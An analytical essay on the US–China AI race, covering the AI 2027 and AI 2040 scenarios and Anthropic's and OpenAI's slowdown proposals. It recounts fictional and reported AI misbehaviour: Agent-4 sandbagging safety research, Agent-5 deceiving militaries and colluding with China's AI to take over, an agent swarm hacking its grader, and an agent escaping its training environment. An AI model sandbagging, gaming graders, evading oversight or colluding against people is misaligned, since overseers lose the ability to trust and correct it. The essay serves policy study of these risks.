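If a state thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, the risk of a disaster that does 20 units of harm adds 2 units to the value of going first, and the risk of one that does 40 adds 4. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument about Google.

Both sides can feel this way about each other, though they can't both be right. The formula also omits the effect of racing on a state's own precautions. If hurrying cuts the state's chance of safety from 80% to 70%, the premium disappears.

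The reply also holds only if the rival believes that superintelligence is coming but doubts that it is dangerous. A government that doubts the dangers because it doubts that superintelligence is coming has little reason to race for it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence yet.

If such a rival existed, evidence about the risk might change its mind, and a joint research project would be more convincing than warnings from a competitor. Rendall and colleagues think collaboration on safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail. This collaboration would be useful even if the rival kept racing, because whoever deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

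## Two scenarios of the race, AI 2027 and AI 2040

A scenario tells a detailed story of how the race could go, with dates, quantities and decisions, whereas a formal model reduces the race to a few choices and payoffs. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours write that millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the leading company uses a two-month lead to work on safety.

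### How the lead shrinks to two months

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. A "progress multiplier" of 3 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in three months without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By then it has a model called Agent-2, which it keeps for internal use.

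Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has only 12% of the world's AI compute, so its government starts to combine the country's AI researchers and chips in a single project. The government also plans to steal OpenBrain's best model. It can probably do this only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China waits for a better model, at the risk of not being able to get in later. In February 2027 its agents copy Agent-2 in under two hours, taking about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers.

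Despite the theft, DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain in August. It has 10% of the world's compute and a multiplier of 10, while OpenBrain has 20% and a multiplier of 25. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which raises the multiplier to 50. Agent-3, the previous model, helps monitor it and finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been holding back on purpose. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide, and it votes 6–4 in each ending.

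### The ending in which AI systems take over

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's rules. China is by now three months behind and frightened, and it offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The President turns down the offer because the United States is winning.

Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it waits. It tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI tells the Chinese military the same about the United States. Both countries respond by building robot factories and automated armies. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which a single new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 is supposed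 to serve both countries but actually serves the AIs that designed it. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The United States stays ahead throughout this ending, but no human holds a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Agent-5 makes a deal with China's AI instead of defeating it, and the result is a singleton with no rival. A balance of power between two countries therefore doesn't protect people if the AIs on both sides would rather bargain with each other than obey.

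### The ending in which a committee takes over

If the committee votes to slow down, researchers question separate copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting each other and shut the model down. They replace it with Safer-1, whose reasoning they can read. Safer-1 has a multiplier of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then, and OpenBrain loses its whole lead by switching. By December 2027 DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's.

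OpenBrain gets ahead again because it has more chips. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute to 50%, five times China's. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

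China's AI, also misaligned, then betrays its government by making a secret deal with OpenBrain's AI. Around 2030, an AI-assisted coup brings down the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly controlled by the United States.

The United States has a DSA in this ending, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials commands the AI that provides it. The scenario leaves open whether the committee returns power to elected institutions or keeps it permanently. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this as the more hopeful ending but do not recommend it.

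### The assumptions behind the endings

The speed of automated research matters most. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything within a year, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. A two-month lead would cover a thirtieth of a five-year takeoff but most of a ten-week one.

The multiplier can overstate OpenBrain's lead. At a multiplier of 50, a two-month lead is worth about eight years of ordinary progress in algorithms. But algorithms provide only about half of AI progress, and the other half, growth in compute, does not speed up. The lead is therefore worth only about four years of ordinary AI progress, far short of the thirty years that Kokotajlo once used as a standard for military dominance. In the story, the lead grows into dominance because research keeps accelerating.

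OpenBrain faces this dilemma because its lead is small. If it had still been six months ahead, it could have replaced Agent-4 and stayed in front. The theft of Agent-2 shortened the lead, which makes caution seem likely to lose it. The theft therefore makes the world more dangerous even though China never overtakes the United States.

In *AI 2027*, a fast industrial build-up finally makes people unnecessary. American factories build about a million cars a month, and the scenario assumes that converting a tenth of them could produce 100,000 robots a month. Production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028, in a robot economy that would double in about a year by itself. If factories took ten years to convert, Agent-5 would depend on human workers for much longer, and people would have more time to discover what it wanted. They might not use that time well, since in the story they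 have already ignored several warnings.

### What has changed since 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. In July 2025 they pushed the median for this milestone back by a year and a half. In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that Kokotajlo had rethought the timeline.

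The reasoning about leads depends on how fast the takeoff is once it starts, so a later date does not undermine it. The forecast about China matters more. In the story, Chinese leaders commit fully to the race in mid-2026 and begin to nationalise AI research. Rendall and colleagues doubted in October 2026 that China was actually racing yet. If Chinese leaders remain unconvinced of the need to race, the United States may have less reason to fear a pause, but may also find it harder to interest China in a treaty.

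### What a story can establish

A detailed story is easy to believe, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 35% chance. *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that AI will kill everyone in 2030, but better evidence that a particular chain of events is possible, because readers can examine each step.

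Writing out a story can also expose gaps in a plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played governments and companies. They say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are. They now recommend "scenario scrutiny" for AI policies, which means trying to write a plausible story in which a policy works. If nobody can write one, the policy is probably worse than it sounds.

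However, the writer of a scenario still decides which events turn out well or badly. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, reduces this problem by using five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can look for policies that work in all of them. By contrast, the two endings of *AI 2027* share the same fast takeoff, so comparing them tests only one decision.

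### Dominance, war or loss of control

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (December 2025) considers what states would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI. It concludes that the superpowers would probably race for a DSA. If AI that powerful proves possible, either one superpower dominates the world permanently, a state that is about to lose starts a war, or people lose control of the AI. *AI 2027* depicts dominance and loss of control but no war, although China has reason to start one in both endings.

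The study also covers countries too weak to race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers could probably replace those supplies within a few years. A smaller nuclear power could threaten to attack a dangerous project, but it would be hard to specify exactly when it would attack, and it could not carry out the threat gradually. The remaining option, which the study calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower. The country then survives as an independent state only if its patron wins the race, avoids a war, keeps control of its AI and respects its allies' sovereignty afterwards.

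These conclusions rest on a strong assumption. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines the result, and that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. This leaves out copying and theft, which can shrink a lead even while research accelerates. The paper acknowledges that the future is harder to predict if AI progress stalls before AI can automate its own development.

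### Plan A: sharing the lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, July 2026) describes what most of the same forecasters think should happen instead. Under its Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in their announcement that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and that Plan A is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo told Scott Alexander that the plan is meant as a floor: anyone who proposes another policy should be able to describe a future at least as good (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*).

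According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, the deal starts with each country declaring its compute and all new training pausing while governments negotiate. Inspectors would probably check that data centres were only running existing models. The pause would prevent anyone from using the negotiations to get further ahead.

When training resumes, companies have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" (Axios' *First look* (2026)). A company that found a better algorithm would have to share it with its rivals, so it could not stockpile secret ideas. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* points out that this weakens the incentive to race. Publication would also let outsiders check how companies trained their models, which would make it harder for an executive to give a model a hidden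 loyalty.

Publication allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up, and the hardware also spreads. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and that of all other countries combined from 12% to 45%. No country would have a majority, and a group that seized control of one company would face many other companies with similar AI.

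Governments would also limit how fast anyone could add chips and robots by auctioning permits, and would pay the proceeds to citizens. The limit is meant to prevent a single country from rapidly building the kind of robot economy that decides the outcome in *AI 2027*. A consortium of governments would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use.

The last safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country secretly began an intelligence explosion, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centres before the first gained a DSA. MAIM relies on a similar threat, but under MACD the countries deliberately make the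 threat easy to carry out.

### Plan B: sabotaging the rival

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) describes Plan B, for a world without a deal, as sabotaging China's AI projects. Sabotage could let the United States spend time on safety work without losing its lead. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks cut China's rate of progress by 40%, so work that would have taken China six months takes ten, which gives the United States four extra months.

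That success comes late in the story, when the United States has much better AI. A year earlier, its cyberattacks on DeepCent do no serious damage, because China has disconnected its main data centres from outside networks. Officials then think that stopping the project would probably require physical strikes. Plan B could therefore start the war that Plan A is supposed to prevent. Even if it worked, Plan B would not by itself share power, and the United States, or whoever controlled its AI, might gain a DSA.

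### Getting both countries to sign

A deal is more plausible than it was in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that concerns about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. But talks about risk are a much smaller step than putting most of a country's data centres within its rival's reach.

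China may see no need for such a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, estimates the American lead at about eight months and argues that this lead is unlikely to bring across-the-board dominance, and that Chinese leaders would be unlikely to believe it if it did. Chinese leaders also have reason to be confident because China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. One of the plan's writers replied that the argument for China's interest would be much weaker if China caught up, but that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

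Another objection in the critique is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The President and Xi bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. Governments may hesitate to sign an agreement under which the next step, if such talks fail, is destroying each other's data centres. The writer replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that the team would welcome a better idea.

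The inspections could concentrate power inside each country, because they would give governments physical access to almost everything people did with AI. Only a tiny share of the world's chips would come with a firm promise not to store users' data. Another commenter argued that the governments carrying out Plan A would always be better off agreeing to drop the protections for everyone else. Publishing research and spreading AI among many companies would make abuse harder, but would not stop two governments from weakening the privacy rules together.

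### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides trusted to check the records without revealing secrets. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. It adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they and chip-producing countries such as Taiwan would demand something in return.

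Hidden data centres are another danger. *AI 2027* assumes that a secret site with 5% as much compute as before would do research only about 5% as fast. Under Plan A, monitored compute keeps growing, so a small secret site would fall further behind unless it grew too. But the published algorithms would help the secret site, and *Additional research for Plan A* says the Plan A team remains very uncertain about covert projects.

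Forethought mainly objects that growth in compute would make cheating at the large, legal data centres far more dangerous. The world's compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The Plan A team itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A cheat could also use all the algorithms that companies had published and the consortium had then banned. Forethought warns that a single secret project could have superintelligence within a week and gain a DSA, and that fear of this could tempt others to cheat first.

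As with MAIM, no signal would be as clear as a missile launch. Governments would probably have to rely on experts to judge whether a rival's AI research had become dangerous, and experts often disagree. In 2040, a government that took a day to decide would act too late.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

If China caught the United States cheating in time to act, carrying out its threat would mean losing its own data centres when the United States retaliated. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage China from punishing the cheating.

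An attack would also weaken China's own position. With the data centres running, the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China in 2040. If both sides lost their data centres, they would be left with the chips each had kept in storage, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal, and the United States would have about ten times as much compute as China. The United States could also have copied its new AI elsewhere before the attack.

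Automated factories could quickly replace destroyed data centres, so China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and the United States could do the same to China. By then, these attacks would wipe out most of both countries' physical economies. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could then cause the same destruction.

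Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, in which governments freeze the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion would still be slower, and governments could add chips later if that proved safer. However, better algorithms are easier to steal than chips and may produce AI whose reasoning people cannot read.

If Plan A failed, it could also help China gain a DSA, because China would have most of the world's best algorithms and far more compute than before, along with its existing industrial strength. Forethought thinks a Chinese DSA would probably lead to a single global dictator. It still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

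## Anthropic's and OpenAI's attempts to slow down and stay ahead

Plan A would need a treaty between two governments that distrust each other. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed smaller steps, including a few that one company could take alone. Both want AI to advance more slowly, but neither wants to fall far behind. This was a change of emphasis for Anthropic, which had spent two years arguing that democracies must stay ahead of China.

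### A coalition of democracies

Amodei described his "entente" strategy in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to give up the contest than to fight a stronger opponent.

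Amodei thought even a temporary advantage would help, and hoped democracies could make it last. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. That would still not be a DSA by Bostrom's definition, because although the United States had no equal in 1991, Russia inherited thousands of nuclear warheads and nobody could have conquered it.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, focuses more on what an adversary could do. His worst case is a global totalitarian dictatorship that relies on AI surveillance and swarms of armed drones. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would prevent this, since a powerful AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. So Amodei seems to believe that a DSA is possible, but he wants democracies to be strong enough to stop anyone else from getting one.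 He also argues that denying chips to China would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the United States and its allies could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

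In the paper's first scenario, governments do this, and China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, they don't, and China is only a few months behind. It makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces.

Anthropic bases its forecast of a longer lead mainly on chips. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models can then help build their successors.

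Chinese companies had stayed close despite having far fewer chips, which Anthropic attributes largely to smuggling and distillation. There is good evidence for some of this. For example, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. But if Chinese researchers are also unusually good at working with few chips, stopping these practices would widen the gap by less than Anthropic expects.

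Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes an ongoing contest instead, which doesn't sound like a competition for a DSA. But it also expects a lead in AI to produce a widening lead in every technology important to national security, and concludes that decisions made in 2026 "will determine the future of transformative AI". The contest has something very like a finish line if one year's decisions can settle it.

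A 24-month lead would be decisive by Kokotajlo's thirty-year standard if research ran at fifteen times its normal speed, and a 12-month lead would be decisive at thirty times. Anthropic does not claim that research will be that fast. It wants a lead big enough to deter aggression and give the United States leverage in negotiations. Such a lead would be less than a DSA but could grow into one.

The paper also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because companies in a close race release models before testing them properly. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

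But each leading American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, so most of the pressure between them would remain even with a two-year national lead.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's approach to domestic competition a "race to the top". Anthropic is meant to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei says the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

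One of Amodei's examples is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that although the strategy works best for the company in the lead, staying in the lead makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. The race to the top doesn't justify the race to superintelligence if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy also works, though less well, for a company that isn't in front, which weakens the case for staying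 in front.

### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that preventing risks was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This process could lead to an intelligence explosion, and Amodei feared that it would outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

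The other cause was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable one could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

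Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn anything useful about their dangers in the extra time. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so there was plenty to study. He believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order:

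1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives outside experts much the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors who work alongside their staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
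3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf was more suspicious, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone does tend to protect whoever is ahead, but a delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself reduces its lead.

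### What the November measures would delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced several measures that apply only to itself, including its pause on general release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It planned to use the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities.

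Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could then increase. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it designs its successor and that successor designs another. His proposed law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models.

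*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time the waiting periods would gain. The forecasters are very uncertain about these estimates.

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
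| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. The estimates for the shorter wait assume that Anthropic maintains it throughout the takeoff.

Each new model has its own waiting period, so the delays add up. If six successive models each had a 14-day waiting period and all research stopped during it, the total delay would be 12 weeks. The actual delay would be much shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. They would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one, which gets larger as AI does more of the research.

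The six-week training delay has less effect than the 14-day wait, even though it is longer. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

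Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Both descriptions could be right. Anthropic may lose a good deal of business if a six-week delay means its next model comes out after a rival's, but that delay may do very little to postpone dangerous AI.

### How much of the lead to spend

Lifland mainly objects that Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do alone. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and in the November essay he seldom mentions international agreements. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow that.

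The disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's better scenario would be just about enough, provided the United States used all of it. If safety takes ten years, no plausible lead would be enough, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

According to Bauschard's summary in *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, since otherwise those projects could pull ahead. If that lead is nine months and China does not slow down at all, a 60 to 90-day wait that postponed the automation of office work by 3.5 to 5 months would alone use up 39% to 56% of the lead.

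Belief in a DSA is part of the reason to slow down, because losing control of an AI that could overpower every army would be a catastrophe. But the same belief makes it frightening to let China build such an AI first. Amodei writes that even if Chinese projects avoided the alignment risks, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". Someone who thought a Chinese lead would be unpleasant but survivable could recommend slowing by more than nine months and accepting second place for a while, whereas someone who expects the leader to dominate the world will want to keep some of the nine months in reserve.

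Amodei's solution to this problem is export controls. If they slow China by six months, the United States can slow down by another six months and keep the same lead. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland would begin by pausing AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible "without losing to China". So even a critic who wants a much longer slowdown accepts roughly the same limit on slowing down when there is no agreement.

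### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not say which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much or for how long. A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival used AI in more factories and had more robots. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, which a higher test score does not provide.

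Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that the state will keep control of it. If AI becomes strong enough to make every other source of power irrelevant, the Chinese government may not control it.

The criticism is fair to the passage in the September essay but less fair to Anthropic's work as a whole. The May paper gives the specific example of Claude Mythos Preview. If a Chinese company had built a model like that first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. Anthropic also argues that a state can use new abilities in cyberattacks or drone swarms within weeks. That is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for drones, because someone has to build them. None of this explains how China would overcome American nuclear weapons.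 Unless China could do that, its lead might be very harmful but would not bring world domination.

China might also react violently to the lead that Anthropic wants for democracies. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. The Decoder described the alliance of democracies that Amodei envisioned in a June essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". But during the Cold War, each side could destroy the other regardless of who led in technology, so both had less reason to fear falling behind.

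### OpenAI's proposed limits

When an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's closed training environment in September, the company responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it argues for shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind.

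Altman and Brockman proposed such rules on the same day Anthropic announced its measures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

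This departs much further from racing than the assist clause in OpenAI's Charter, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which company deserves to win. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A shared limit would also shrink leads. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead when it reaches the limit, and has to stop for six months until safeguards are ready. Its rival reaches the same limit three months later, so both resume from the same point. A 90-day wait after each new model, by contrast, would delay both companies and leave the leader about three months ahead. Limits of OpenAI's kind would therefore make it harder for any participating company to build a decisive lead. They would do the same for countries if China took part, but if only American companies did,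 China would catch up while they waited.

### What perplexity leaves out

A shared limit requires a shared measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, or pieces of words, the calculation is:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity = exp(loss)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a model gives each correct word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, as though it were choosing at random among 20 words. Better models give the correct words higher probabilities, so their perplexity is lower. With a probability of 1/10 for each word, for example, it is 10.

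The measure is attractive because it keeps improving smoothly after models reach the maximum score on ordinary tests. Pachocki also published OpenAI's results, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's loss figures and was eager to develop shared measures, but had three objections to a limit based on loss.

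The first is that developers train models in two stages, and loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

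Companies could also cheat. Kaplan expects that a developer could change its training methods to make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable, and that this would cost almost nothing.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

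In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap would stretch a year of progress to about 23 months. That delay would be much longer than the waiting periods offer, but Ivanov doubts the result is reliable because companies under a cap would put far more effort into whatever it did not cover.

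Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others, including a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure in a way that competitors would accept, and a model that can evade monitoring might hide how capable it is.

### Antitrust law, verification and companies that stay out

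American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement to delay better models could count as such a limit even if its purpose was safety. Companies can still legally act alike if each decides for itself, which could be why Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, has each company adopt common limits individually.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and think that safety talks can go ahead without one. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also end up discussing prices or how to keep out new competitors. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

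In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says companies first have to agree on what pacing means. They could limit capabilities, the computing power they use for research, or the share of their resources that goes into new models. Lifland prefers a limit on computing power for research, and doubts that anyone can yet reliably judge whether a model is safe enough to go ahead with.

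Companies would then have to convince each other that they were complying. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools to do this, but Singer says the science of verification is still at an early stage. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the evidence. They would be especially useful for enforcing a waiting period, since a company could easily use a new model for research a few days early without outsiders noticing.

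Leicht thinks the world would face almost as much risk if a single major developer ignored the agreement as with no agreement. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited the recent progress of its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself, which is the process Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic's measures bind only Anthropic, so if it falls behind, the most advanced AI will come from a company that has not committed to a delay.

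### Talks with China

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economic growth, and thinks China might change its position if its own companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

Anthropic's policy makes a deal with China harder in one respect. Anthropic wants the United States to negotiate with China while tightening export controls, and it expects talks to go best when the American lead is large. A bigger lead would give the United States more to bargain with. But Chinese leaders may see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve that lead, especially when it comes from a company that campaigns to cut off China's access to chips. In a television interview shortly before Xi visited Washington, Amodei said that he had "a hawkish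 position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

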